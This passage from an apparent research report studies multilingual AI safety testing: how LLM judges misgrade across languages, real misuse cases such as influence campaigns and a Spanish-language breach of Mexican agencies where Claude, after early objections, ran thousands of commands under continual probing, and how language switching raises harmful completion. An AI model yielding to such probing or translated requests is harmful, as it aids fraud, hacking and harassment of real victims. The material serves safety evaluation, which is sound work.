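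Disagreement was higher than in the chat exercise, but the two aren't directly comparable. This time the organizers kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet, so the annotators were less likely to be influenced by them.

The judges were again mostly too lenient. They sometimes passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, while people counted this as partial compliance. But in Mandarin, both judges were stricter than people. In Farsi, the small judge was too lenient on fraud but more often too strict on leakage, so a tester can't correct every language by the same amount.

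The most direct evidence of false differences comes from comparing verdicts on the same task in two languages. In 5% of cases, the Farsi evaluators found that people graded the English and Farsi runs alike but the large judge did not. For the small judge, the figure was 15%. In one Telugu task, the agents posed as a sales agent and gave a customer a payment code. Annotators found that both agents had completed the harmful task in both languages, but the small judge failed the English version and passed the Telugu one.

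The Japanese evaluators reported pass rates from both people and one of the judges, so the resulting gaps can be compared. A positive gap means the agent did better in English.

| Task and agent | People: English / Japanese | Judge: English / Japanese | Gap according to people | Gap according to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, Model A | 49% / 44% | 65.6% / 57.8% | +5 | +8 |
| Harmful request, Model B | 33% / 27% | 52.7% / 33.3% | +6 | +19 |
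| Injection, Model A | 66% / 58% | 26.3% / 28.9% | +8 | −3 |
| Injection, Model B | 8% / 13% | 13.2% / 10.5% | −5 | +3 |
| Vague or risky request, Model A | 68% / 72% | 68.0% / 82.6% | −4 | −15 |
| Vague or risky request, Model B | 28% / 35% | 72.0% / 48.0% | −7 | +24 |

For harmful requests to Model B, the judge was too lenient in both languages, but more so in English, which tripled the apparent gap between them. In three of the six rows, the judge's gap has the opposite sign from the gap people found. The last four rows rest on only 25 or 38 tasks per language, so their exact values are unreliable. Even so, an evaluator who relied on this judge would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how Model B handles vague requests.

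A judge's accuracy also depends on which agent it is grading. On Kiswahili fraud tasks, the large judge disagreed with people on 19.5% of Model A's runs and 40.3% of Model B's. Model B often asked for more information instead of refusing or complying, which made its runs harder to classify. An agent's grades will probably be less reliable in languages where it behaves more ambiguously.

### Choosing a panel of judges

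To choose the three judges for ROK-FORTRESS, the test that varied language and setting separately, Lee and colleagues had two people label 1,489 yes/no questions about models' answers. They then tried all 2,024 possible panels from 24 candidate judges and compared them by F1, a score from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Precision is the share of the judge's "harmful" verdicts that are correct. In the invented example above, it is 190/206 = 92% in English and 150/166 = 90% in the other language. F1 is 0.94 in English and 0.82 in the other language.

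F1 doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors. A judge that caught 184 of the 200 harmful answers but also flagged 65 harmless ones would also have an F1 of 0.82. Its observed rate would be 24.9%, compared with 16.6% for the judge in the example. Testers therefore need the two error rates as well as F1.

The best panel was different for each version of the prompts.

| Version | Best panel | F1 |
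|---|---|---|
| English, US setting | Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, o4-mini | 0.882 |
| Korean, US setting | K-EXAONE, Kanana 2, o4-mini | 0.810 |
| English, Korean setting | HyperCLOVA X, Kimi K2, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.852 |
| Korean, Korean setting | GPT-5.2, HyperCLOVA X, Solar Open | 0.855 |

The panel of judges with the highest F1 in English, 0.882, scored 0.754 on the fully transcreated Korean version. Some of this drop is to be expected, because the best of 2,024 panels on a small sample was probably lucky. But another panel reached 0.855 on the same Korean answers, so they weren't too hard to grade. A developer who chose judges only by their English results could easily have picked a poor panel for Korean.

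Lee and colleagues instead chose HyperCLOVA X, o4-mini and Kimi K2, which scored between 0.783 and 0.864 on all four versions. This panel is more consistent, but its accuracy still varies enough to distort small differences. To check the main finding, the researchers recalculated the language effect from human labels on 97 tasks. All five models they checked still produced less harm in Korean, although the difference was statistically significant for only two. The judges therefore don't seem to explain the direction of the effect, but its size is less certain.

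Some judges also declined to grade some items. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single judge, with an F1 of 0.824, but it graded only 77.4% of the items. o4-mini graded all of them and scored 0.823. If a judge declines to grade the most harmful answers, the remaining answers will make the tested model look safer than it is. If the judge declines more often in one language, this adds another false difference between languages.

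### Where judges and people agreed

In OmnilingualGAIA2, the translated phone tasks, the judge's verdicts matched people's much more closely. The judge's original instructions contained only English examples of acceptable messages, so it could reject a correct message for being in another language. Caciolai and colleagues removed this bias from the instructions, adapted the checks to the other languages, and replaced the original judge model with GPT-OSS-120B, which needs less computing power.

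They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In ROK-FORTRESS, the two human annotators agreed on 94.0% of questions. They would have agreed on about 52% by chance, so their kappa was 0.874.

On the OmnilingualGAIA2 runs that depended on the LLM judge, its agreement with human grades (kappa) ranged from 0.886 in Turkish to 0.971 in English and Chinese. These figures probably overstate the judge's accuracy in ordinary use. The researchers machine-translated English runs that people had graded and kept the original grades. This tests whether the judge gives the same verdict on the same content in another language, but not how it handles what agents actually write in Turkish, including their mistakes and switches into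 English. Caciolai and colleagues also caution that their human annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

Even this judge made odd mistakes, and grading errors accounted for about 10% of Claude's extra failures outside English. In one Spanish run, it rejected an email for misspelling a guest's name as "Dupon", although the agent had correctly written "Dupont". In Japanese, it rejected two messages for leaving out the currency of a price but accepted a third with the same omission. Errors like these make an agent look less capable than it is.

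The judge's narrow task probably explains much of the high agreement. Code checked most of the agent's actions, and the judge only compared the remaining text with an expected answer. In the institutes' exercises, judges often had to decide whether a request was malicious, whether a warning was sufficient and whether partial compliance counted as harm. The password cases show that a judge can still fail at a narrow task if it doesn't recognize different ways of giving the same answer. But these tests differed in many other ways, so they can't show how much each factor matters.

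According to Caciolai and colleagues' summary, *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) found that when the order of two agent runs was changed, judges comparing them in some languages gave consistent verdicts only about as often as expected by chance. Most of the tests described here grade one run at a time, so they avoid this error. The same summary cites evidence that judges prefer text translated back from another language to text written by people, so a judge that does well on translated runs may do worse on native writing.

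Large differences between languages are easier to trust than small ones. In the item response study by Zhang and colleagues, Grok models without a reasoning step gave unsafe answers almost twice as often in English as in Bengali. If the judge's lower sensitivity in Bengali were the only cause, the judge would have missed nearly half of the unsafe Bengali answers that it would have caught in English. The Japanese chat results show that a judge can miss that many. But the researchers also read a sample of the answers themselves, and their findings suggested that the difference was real. A difference of 2 or 3 points without any human labels would be much weaker evidence.

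## The languages threat actors use and the tests that cover them

Researchers wrote or translated the harmful requests in the experiments described so far. Companies that run AI services see real threat actors' requests, and some public reports give the language of the prompts. In most of these cases, the threat actors wrote their prompts in their own language but often wanted the output in the language of the people they were targeting.

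### What the operators asked for

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers three groups that wanted help with hacking. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion), and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a Russian one. The Spanish case in the table is a breach of Mexican government agencies, which Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes based on research by Gambit Security, an Israeli company.

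| Operation | Prompts | Output wanted | What the model refused or left out | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against US data centers | Simplified Chinese | English, Chinese | Personal attacks on a dissident | Wrote comments, made images, edited internal reports |
| Campaign against US tariffs and technology policy | Simplified Chinese | English, Chinese, Italian, Japanese | How to collect data for a surveillance system | Wrote comments, drew cartoons, gave general advice on storing data |
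| Malware developer | Russian | Code | Direct requests for malicious software | Wrote pieces of code that also have legitimate uses |
| Group resembling known North Korean hackers | Korean | Code, emails in Korean | Openly malicious requests | Helped with programming, drafted apparent phishing emails |
| Group targeting Taiwan's chip industry and US academics | Chinese | Code, emails in Chinese, English and Japanese | Openly malicious requests | Drafted polite emails later used for phishing, corrected code |
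| Campaign promoting a fake research institute | Russian | Mostly English, some German | No refusal reported | Wrote social media posts |
| Breach of Mexican agencies | Spanish | Plans, commands on real networks | Some requests, mostly early on | Carried out thousands of commands |

ChatGPT responded differently to similar requests from the two Chinese influence operations. It refused to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying for the first group, but the second group used it to generate large batches of comments, some meant to harass dissidents. Both groups wrote in Simplified Chinese, so the language can't explain the difference.

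In the three hacking cases, OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the operators abilities they couldn't have got from public sources. The models refused to write outright malware for the Russian-speaking developer but wrote code for smaller tasks, which the developer probably assembled elsewhere. They mainly helped the Chinese-speaking group work faster and write emails that suited local norms.

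Better emails can still be a large gain for someone who writes the victim's language badly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes fraudsters, probably in Cambodia, who posed as American lawyers. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their victims, and sometimes asked for "American English". A test in which an English speaker asks for a polite English email would show almost no uplift, even though such an email may be most of the uplift these fraudsters get.

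The split between prompt language and output language also matters for refusals. Most multilingual safety tests make a request in one language and expect the answer in the same language. When a Chinese operator asks in Chinese for English comments, the result depends on how readily the model refuses Chinese requests and how well it writes in English, usually its strongest language. A test entirely in Chinese would tend to understate the quality of those comments, while one entirely in English could misjudge how often the model refuses.

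Some operators get local knowledge from people rather than from a model. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research center that Russian operators ran in Latin America. The center recruited local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, including creating fake leaked documents.

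### The Mexican breach

According to Gambit, an unknown hacker wrote to Claude in Spanish for about a month from December 2025 and stole 150 gigabytes of government data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Claude at first warned the hacker about signs of malicious intent and objected that some instructions didn't fit the legitimate purpose the hacker had claimed. The hacker then changed approach, and Claude ran commands on government networks, though it still refused occasional requests.

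Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) gives later and more detailed figures. One operator broke into nine agencies between late December and mid-February, using 1,088 prompts in 34 sessions. Claude ran 5,317 commands, about five per prompt.

Parts of the story are disputed. Gambit reports that the hacker got advice from ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems, but OpenAI said its tools had refused the hacker's attempts. Mexico's electoral institute said it found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Gambit published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to want attention. However, Anthropic confirmed that it had investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

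Nothing in these accounts suggests that Spanish made Claude easier to misuse. Claude understood the prompts well enough to notice problems in the hacker's story, and Anthropic attributes Claude's eventual failure to continual probing. That fits the agent experiments on AgentHarm, where repeated attempts raised scores far more than changing the language did. But we can't tell from this case whether the hacker would have needed more or fewer attempts in English.

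### Limits of the case evidence

Nobody has published results from running the same requests in English for any of these cases. A refusal in Chinese or compliance in Russian therefore doesn't show whether the model was more or less cautious than it would have been in English. The companies have the original prompts, so they could check by rerunning them in both languages on the same model.

The reports also cover only users who were caught. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no record with a company such as OpenAI. In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models running locally.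 The case shows that a refusal by one model may not stop an operation, but it is little help in comparing languages because OpenAI doesn't give the language of the refused request.

Investigators also used language to help identify users, which probably biases the sample toward people who prompt in their own language. Korean prompts, along with working hours and topics, helped link one group to earlier North Korean activity. Another group claimed to work for a Hong Kong company but wrote in Simplified Chinese, although Hong Kong typically uses traditional characters.

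Some operators try to hide their native language. In the Russian campaign of 2026, they told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic signs that they were Russian. ChatGPT hadn't written their website, though, and one article there called Germany's "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because translation software had left the Russian word for a traffic light in place.

Published cases can't show what share of threat actors work in each language, because a threat actor who prompts in good English gives investigators one fewer clue. OpenAI did find an account, probably Russian, that was used to write about African politics, mostly with English prompts. But the prompts sometimes included pasted instructions in Russian from a manager, and the investigation had begun with a tip from Meta. In another network, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina, most users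 prompted in Russian, but a hired worker in Pakistan used English.

The main prompt languages in these cases are Chinese, Russian, Korean, Spanish and English, all of which have plenty of training text. None of the operators above seems to have used a low-resource language to get around refusals, the attack that worried researchers in 2023. This may be because few people try it, or because investigators look harder at Russian and Chinese groups than at others. For now, the cases support more testing in Russian, which appears in relatively few of the experiments in earlier sections, more strongly than they support the assumption that misuse is concentrated in the languages where small open-weight models refuse least.

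### Cyber tests outside English

Few tests of dangerous capabilities exist in languages other than English. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran one in its second joint exercise. The UK led the cyber testing, which evaluated Mistral Large on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 professional-level security puzzles for agents, and on cyber prompts developed by France. Japan and South Korea supplied translations of the benchmarks.

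The exercise used 13,000 cyber prompts, and the model answered each one ten times. The figure the exercise is known for, "over 130,000" prompts, counts these runs. The published summary doesn't break the 13,000 prompts down by language. For Cybench, the UK ran 40 tasks in English and Korean, ten times in each language, for a total of 800 runs. Japan used Cybench data for its own comparison of Japanese and English.

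This exercise directly tested whether changing the language changes a model's cyber skills, and it showed that institutes can run such a test. However, the summary gives no cyber scores for any language, so it is unclear whether Mistral Large did better or worse in Korean. The main findings are about the need for human reviewers, clearer grading rules and shared software.

Even with scores, Cybench could have detected only a fairly large effect. Suppose each task gets a single pass-or-fail result in each language and the agent solves no new tasks in Korean. The agent would then have to solve at least four fewer of the 40 tasks in Korean than in English, a gap of 10 percentage points, before chance became an unlikely explanation under the McNemar test. An agent that solves only two tasks in English can't show a gap that large. Ten runs per task give more information than a single result, but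 they don't help with tasks the agent never solves in either language.

The third exercise didn't vary language in its cyber part. Seah and colleagues report tests in nine languages only for fraud and data leakage. To test cyber skills, the institutes ran two open-weight models, labeled E and F, on Cybench and on 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark. They varied the randomness setting, the number of attempts, the token limit, the wording of the agent's instructions and the tools available.

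Most of these changes had little effect on success. The choice of benchmark mattered most, since both models did much worse on Cybench than on Intercode. Higher randomness lowered the success of one model, labelled Model E in the full report of Seah and colleagues' exercise but Model F in the online summary. Rewording the agent's instructions made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence about translation, which changes every word and may change the language the agent reasons in.

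The results are still useful for planning a language comparison. On Intercode, Model F solved 57% of tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model E 49%. If a tester ran each task once in English and once in Korean, many tasks would seem to show a language effect when the agent had just been lucky in one run. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five runs per language would have been a reasonable minimum for these models.

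The token results suggest that weaker agents would lose little by working in a language that needs more tokens. Although Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, doubling the allowance from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, and both models gained little beyond 1 million. In a language that needs twice as many tokens as English, an allowance of 2.5 million would be equivalent to 1.25 million in English, which is still above that point. AISI found that more capable agents kept improving with larger budgets, so they would lose more.

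Software faults could also distort a comparison. The two models ran into problems with the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. If translating a task breaks a file path or a reference, only the translated version has that fault.

### The gap in cyber and weapons tests

According to the Frontier Model Forum, tests of advanced cyber and CBRN capabilities are especially concentrated in English. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages and tend to deal with harms such as toxicity, hate speech and child safety. In February 2026, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments recognized the need for more evaluations in under-represented languages.

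ROK-FORTRESS is a partial exception, since nearly a third of its Korean and English tasks concern such weapons. But its risk score doesn't measure uplift, which is how much more an answer would help a Korean-speaking attacker than the books and websites they can already read.

The Forum gives two reasons why English tests might miss a danger. The better-known one is that a model may refuse less reliably in other languages. The other is that some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages, so an English test may understate what a model can provide when it draws on those sources. On ordinary agent tasks, by contrast, English scores usually overstated performance in other languages.

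The second reason is plausible, but the Forum's brief contains no measurement of it. A model might answer an English question using something it learned from a Russian document, and the English test would then reveal that knowledge. The understatement would be largest if knowledge transferred poorly between languages, or if an agent had to search the web and looked only at English pages. The ordinary agent tests described earlier cannot settle this, because their translated tasks were originally written in English and rarely needed knowledge available only in another language.

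The same answer may also be more dangerous in one place than another. The Forum gives the example of a country with weak controls on access to biological materials, where information of little use elsewhere could be a real help to an attacker. A translated test with an English grading scheme would rate the answer the same in both places.

The shortage has practical causes. Each test needs people who know both the language and the weapon or attack, and few people know both. Export control laws may restrict who can see the material. Each additional translator, translation service or grading platform could leak dangerous details. A translated test may also lose its value if the English original was in the model's training data, since the model could recognize the questions in another language. These problems explain why the weapons tests that matter most for judging risk are among the hardest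 to translate, but they aren't evidence that the results would be the same in every language.

### Harms missing from an English threat model

Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that translating a benchmark can't add harms missing from its threat model, meaning its list of harms, attacks and settings. The developers who write the list tend to work in English and assume American or British law and Western institutions. Automated attackers can search the list faster and more cheaply than people can, but they won't find harms that aren't on it. Translating the benchmark into Hindi, for example, may even remove the slang, euphemisms, political references and mixing of languages that an attack in Hindi would use.

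Gaikwad draws on two older cases. In 1993, Ross Anderson studied fraud at cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty systems and careless procedures. Academic cryptographers had been testing the mathematics of the encryption, which was sound. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood, mostly on people with light skin. The devices were later found to miss dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. In both cases the test was accurate for what it covered, and people with different experience had to point out what it left out.

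These cases show that such blind spots can last for years, but not how large the blind spot is in AI testing. Gaikwad cites a study that found up to 195% more safety failures in non-English conversations than in English ones. But the non-English conversations had several turns and the English ones had only one, so language may account for only part of the difference.

Whether an English benchmark covers a harm depends on how finely one counts harms. *Jeonse* fraud, the Korean rental scam mentioned earlier, is missing from the benchmark if each scheme is a separate harm. If the list has a general entry for property fraud, the benchmark covers *jeonse* fraud in principle but has no prompt that would show how a model handles it. Counting each scheme separately supports Gaikwad's claim that someone has to enlarge the list, whereas a list with a general entry is adequate and only needs local examples.

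Gaikwad names three results that would count against the argument:

- An automated attacker that works only from an English-centered list finds local harms as often as testers from the places concerned.
- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and countries.
- Systems for reporting incidents take in harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English.

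CAGE's prompts began as English ones and succeeded in the Korean experiments, which suggests that an English list of harms can be a useful starting point once someone adds local material. But CAGE didn't work from the English list alone, and it didn't compare its harms with those that Korean testers would have thought of themselves.

Gaikwad ran a small experiment as a first test of the second. Gaikwad put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to Llama 3.1 8B in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small filter model, Llama Guard 3 1B, labelled the answers. Gaikwad dropped 25 copyright requests because they measured language skill more than safety. For example, the model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba. The table shows the results for the other 75 requests.

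| Language | Unsafe answers to 50 plain requests | Unsafe answers to 25 requests with added context | Total out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Overall, 35 of the 375 non-English answers (9.3%) were unsafe. English had no unsafe answers, so the McNemar statistic for each other language equals its number of unsafe answers. These values range from 5 to 8, all above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. The test is only approximate with so few cases, but the model was probably less safe in these languages than in English.

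However, the experiment doesn't test the main argument, because all the requests came from an English benchmark. It shows that the model refuses known harmful requests less often after translation, which is better evidence for the older finding that small open-weight models refuse less reliably outside English. It can't show that the benchmark lacks harms specific to Yoruba or Hindi speakers, or how any missing harms are distributed.

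The exact rates are also doubtful. Atil and colleagues tested the same model, using GPT-4o as the grader, and found that it answered about half of the plain HarmBench requests unsafely in Bengali and Swahili, compared with 8% and 4% in Gaikwad's experiment. Gaikwad's small filter may have missed many unsafe answers, though the translations and settings may also have differed. Gaikwad acknowledges that no Yoruba speaker checked the labels. The paper also compares its low rates with a 79% success rate against GPT-4 in 2023 and suggests that safety training has improved, but the model and the experiment were different.

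Gaikwad worries that developers fix only the harms they hear about. Databases of AI incidents rely heavily on English-language news, so developers may never learn of a harm that people discuss only in another language. The misuse cases suggest that this is less of a problem for companies that can inspect their own users' activity. OpenAI, for example, found and banned accounts whose users prompted in Chinese, Korean and Russian, without relying on complaints from English-speaking victims.

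That channel also has gaps. Gambit uncovered the Mexican breach from publicly available traces of the attack, and nobody can monitor an open-weight model that someone runs privately. Anthropic says it uses examples of malicious activity to improve Claude. Measuring how long such improvements take in each language would test Gaikwad's third prediction more fairly than counting banned accounts.

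## From test scores to estimates of risk

An agent completes a harmful task only if it attempts the task and succeeds. Changing the language can make an attempt more likely but success less likely, or the reverse, so an evaluator has to combine the two probabilities before deciding whether an English test overstates or understates the risk.

### Attempts and success

Let *a*(L) be the chance that the agent attempts a harmful task requested in language L, and *c*(L) the chance that it succeeds once it attempts the task. The chance of a completed harmful task is then *a*(L) × *c*(L). An English test understates the risk in L if

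*a*(L) × *c*(L) > *a*(English) × *c*(English)

Dividing both sides by *a*(English) × *c*(L) gives

*a*(L) / *a*(English) > *c*(English) / *c*(L)

In other words, attempts must rise by a larger factor than success falls.

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of the harmless phone tasks in OmnilingualGAIA2 in English and 73.6% in the other languages, so its success rate was 1.12 times as high in English. If harmful tasks followed the same pattern, the English test would understate the risk in other languages only if Claude attempted more than 1.12 times as many of them in those languages as in English. For example, if it attempted 40% of harmful tasks in English, it would have to attempt more than about 45% in the other languages.

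This is not an estimate of the risk from Claude. It assumes that language affects harmful tasks as much as harmless ones, that every completed task does equal harm, and that the requests Claude attempts are about as difficult as those it refuses. The last assumption can matter a lot. Suppose an agent attempts half of all requests, and could complete 80% of the easy half and 20% of the hard half. Multiplying its 50% attempt rate by its 50% average success rate implies that it completes 25% of all requests, but it would complete 40% if it attempted only the easy ones and 10% if it attempted only the hard ones.

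The threshold also depends on how reliable the agent has to be. The table uses the scores that Caciolai and colleagues give for Claude in each language.

| Standard of success | English | Ten other languages | Rise in attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three runs | 82.7% | 73.6% | 12% |
| A single run | 71.3% | 57.3% | 24% |
| All three runs | 57.4% | 39.9% | 44% |

The first row applies to an attack the actor can easily repeat (*a* is then the chance of an attempt in any of the three runs). The last row applies to a scheme that has to work every time. Translation errors inflate all three thresholds. If fixing them cut the gap in the first row to about 3 points, as estimated earlier, attempts would have to rise by only 4% to reach that row's threshold.

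Some measured differences in refusal are larger than these thresholds. In the national AI institutes' test of fraud and data leakage, Model A failed to refuse 51% of harmful requests in English and 78% in Telugu, or about 1.5 times as many. If every request it failed to refuse counts as an attempt, the English test understates the risk in Telugu unless the model's success rate is more than a third lower in Telugu than in English. In ROK-FORTRESS, the closed models refused more harmful prompts in Korean than in English, so an English test would overstate the risk in Korean unless the models were better at the harmful work in Korean.

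The attempt rate can't exceed 100%, so a model that attempts nearly every task in English can't attempt many more in another language. With Claude's scores in the first row, the English test can't understate the risk once the English attempt rate exceeds 89%. If someone has removed an open-weight model's safety training and it attempts every task in every language, only the difference in success rate matters.

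### Actors who can switch languages

For someone who can use only one language, an English score can overestimate or underestimate the risk. If someone can switch between languages, including English, and uses whichever works best, their chance of success is the highest value of *a*(L) × *c*(L) among those languages. This can't be lower than the value for English, so for these actors a correctly measured English score is a lower bound on the risk.

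They can do even better by choosing a language for each task. Talokar and colleagues calculated a partial score from each harmful task's best result in any of seven languages. For GPT-5.1 it was 56.9, compared with 33.8 in English alone. Part of the increase comes from having up to seven times as many attempts. Doubling the attempts in English from five to ten raised GPT-5.1's score by 4.4 points. If every doubling helped equally, seven times as many attempts, or about 2.8 doublings, would add about 12 of the 23 points. By the same calculation, extra attempts would account for about half of the increase for Gemini 3 Flash and three-quarters for Qwen3-Next. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that the choice of language adds something beyond the extra attempts.

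An actor might also switch languages partway through a task. Suppose an agent attempts 40% of harmful tasks in English and completes 80% of those, while in another language it attempts 60% and completes 50% of those. In separate tests, it would complete 32% of all the tasks in English and 30% in the other language. If the actor could get the agent to start in the other language and continue in English without a new refusal, it would complete 60% × 80% = 48%, more than in either single-language test. The Frontier Model Forum lists mixed-language prompts and text rewritten in another script among the attacks that multilingual tests should cover.

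Machine translation puts many people who don't speak English in the same position as those who do, but in MAPS, translating the question recovered only about half of the accuracy lost on research tasks. An actor who depends on imperfect translation may therefore not reach the English score, in which case that score is not a lower bound on what the agent can do for them.

It also fails if the English test is a poor measurement. A small token budget, a weak harness or a model that refuses more because it recognizes the test can produce a score below what a real user would achieve in English. The test also has to involve the same task. A fraudster who targets Korean pensioners can write prompts in English but still needs the messages in Korean, so a test with English-speaking victims doesn't provide a lower bound for that fraud.

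The actor doesn't know in advance which language will work best, so they must find it by trial and error. Each refused request gives the provider another chance to notice the account. This limits what the actor gains from switching languages, though much less if they run an open-weight model on their own computer.

Even where an English score is a valid lower bound, a low score can't show that a model is safe. A developer deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how much more an actor could achieve by switching languages. A high English score is still good evidence of danger, whatever happens in other languages.

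### Uplift and the alternatives

A harmful task completed with a model's help matters less if the user could have done it without the model. Measuring uplift therefore also requires measuring what similar people achieve without the model. This baseline varies by language because the available books, websites, forums and software vary. An invented example shows how a model can provide more uplift in a language where it scores lower.

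| Share of people who complete the task | English speakers | Speakers of another language |
|---|---|---|
| With the model | 60% | 50% |
| Without the model, searching in their own language | 45% | 15% |
| **Uplift** | **15 points** | **35 points** |

The model is less useful in absolute terms to the second group, but it adds more to what they could already do. The opposite can happen when the best technical material is in the actor's own language and English speakers can't easily find it.

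The Frontier Model Forum recommends web-search and reference baselines in each target language. It also wants the baseline to reflect the user's expertise, time and tools, and it prefers studies of what people achieve with a model over question-and-answer sets. A baseline limited to search results in the target language is a good start, but it would be too low for many actors. If the second group in the example could translate English websites and reach 35% without the model, its uplift would fall from 35 points to 15. The baseline should also include older models that people can already download, since the aim is to measure what the new model adds.

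### From completed tasks to real-world harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack from four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They first estimate these factors for attackers without AI, then ask experts how the estimates would change if the attackers used a model with a given score on the cybersecurity benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench.

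Language can affect all four factors, but a test score mainly provides evidence about the third, the success rate. Suppose 100 actors each make 10 attempts a year, 6% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $20,000 in damage. The expected damage is $1.2 million a year. If a model that works in the local language triples the number of actors but only 4% of their attempts succeed, the expected damage doubles to $2.4 million a year, even though the success rate has fallen by a third.

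Using their models, Murray and colleagues estimated that AI at the time increased the risk in seven of nine scenarios, with no single factor accounting for most of the increase. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about probabilities. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Adding language to the models would make the estimates even less certain, because there is little data on how many actors would start attacking if an AI model worked well in their language. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), suggests checking predictions against recorded harm, and reviewing a risk model if it predicts ten times the damage but the yearly figures don't change. Evaluators could do the same for each country or language with good records.

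*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues more broadly that a capability score leaves out whether threat actors would adopt the tool and how much harm it would let them do. Its main example is phishing. Language models write convincing emails cheaply, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. A monitoring group saw a sharp drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web domains. The difficulty of writing emails may never have been what limited phishing. If so, a model that writes better Thai or Korean emails would also add less harm than its scores suggest, except for actors whose main obstacle is the victim's language.

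Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 realistic technical questions that an attacker might ask, none of which stated a malicious purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 90% to 99% of them, and 33% to 55% of the answers were correct. The same models complied with only 8% to 34% of openly malicious cybercrime requests from HarmBench. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk moderate, because the help sped up known techniques but did not enable complete beginners or new kinds of attack.

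The difference between the two sets of requests affects language comparisons. Many multilingual tests translate openly malicious requests, for which the refusal rate in English is high, so translation can lower it a lot. When attackers disguise their purpose and the model already answers over 90% of requests in English, translation can hardly increase compliance, so its effect on the quality of the help matters more.

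The verdict of moderate risk is out of date because it concerned chat assistants released in 2024 or earlier, and an agent has since run thousands of commands in the breach of Mexican government agencies. The criticism of relying on scores alone still holds, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that test conditions differ from real-world use. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge the counterargument that broad testing is useful as an early warning, since nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. That is a good reason to test more languages even before anyone knows the real-world risk in each.

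### How many tasks a comparison needs

Many of the tests described so far are too small to detect a modest effect of language. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of tasks that a paired comparison needs. For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, it becomes

*N* = 7.85 × (*d* − *g*²) / *g*²

where *g* is the gap between the languages and *d* is the share of tasks on which they disagree, both written as fractions. The number 7.85 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none.

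Caciolai and colleagues' results for Claude provide realistic values. Of the 6,056 task-language pairs mentioned earlier, Claude solved 817 only in English and 320 only in the other language. The languages therefore disagreed on 1,137 pairs, or 18.8%, and the gap was (817 − 320) / 6,056 = 8.2%. The formula gives

*N* = 7.85 × (0.188 − 0.082²) / 0.082² ≈ 211 tasks

The 6,056 pairs aren't independent, because they reuse the same tasks in ten languages, but they are good enough for planning. If the share of disagreements stays the same, detecting smaller gaps requires far more tasks.

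| Gap to detect, in points | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 140 |
| 8.2 | 211 |
| 5 | 582 |
| 3 | 1,630 |
| 2 | 3,677 |

Detecting the 8.2-point gap would take about 389 tasks per language if each language had different tasks. Pairing, which uses the same tasks in every language, cuts that number by nearly half. Kotawala found a similar reduction when comparing models on public leaderboards.

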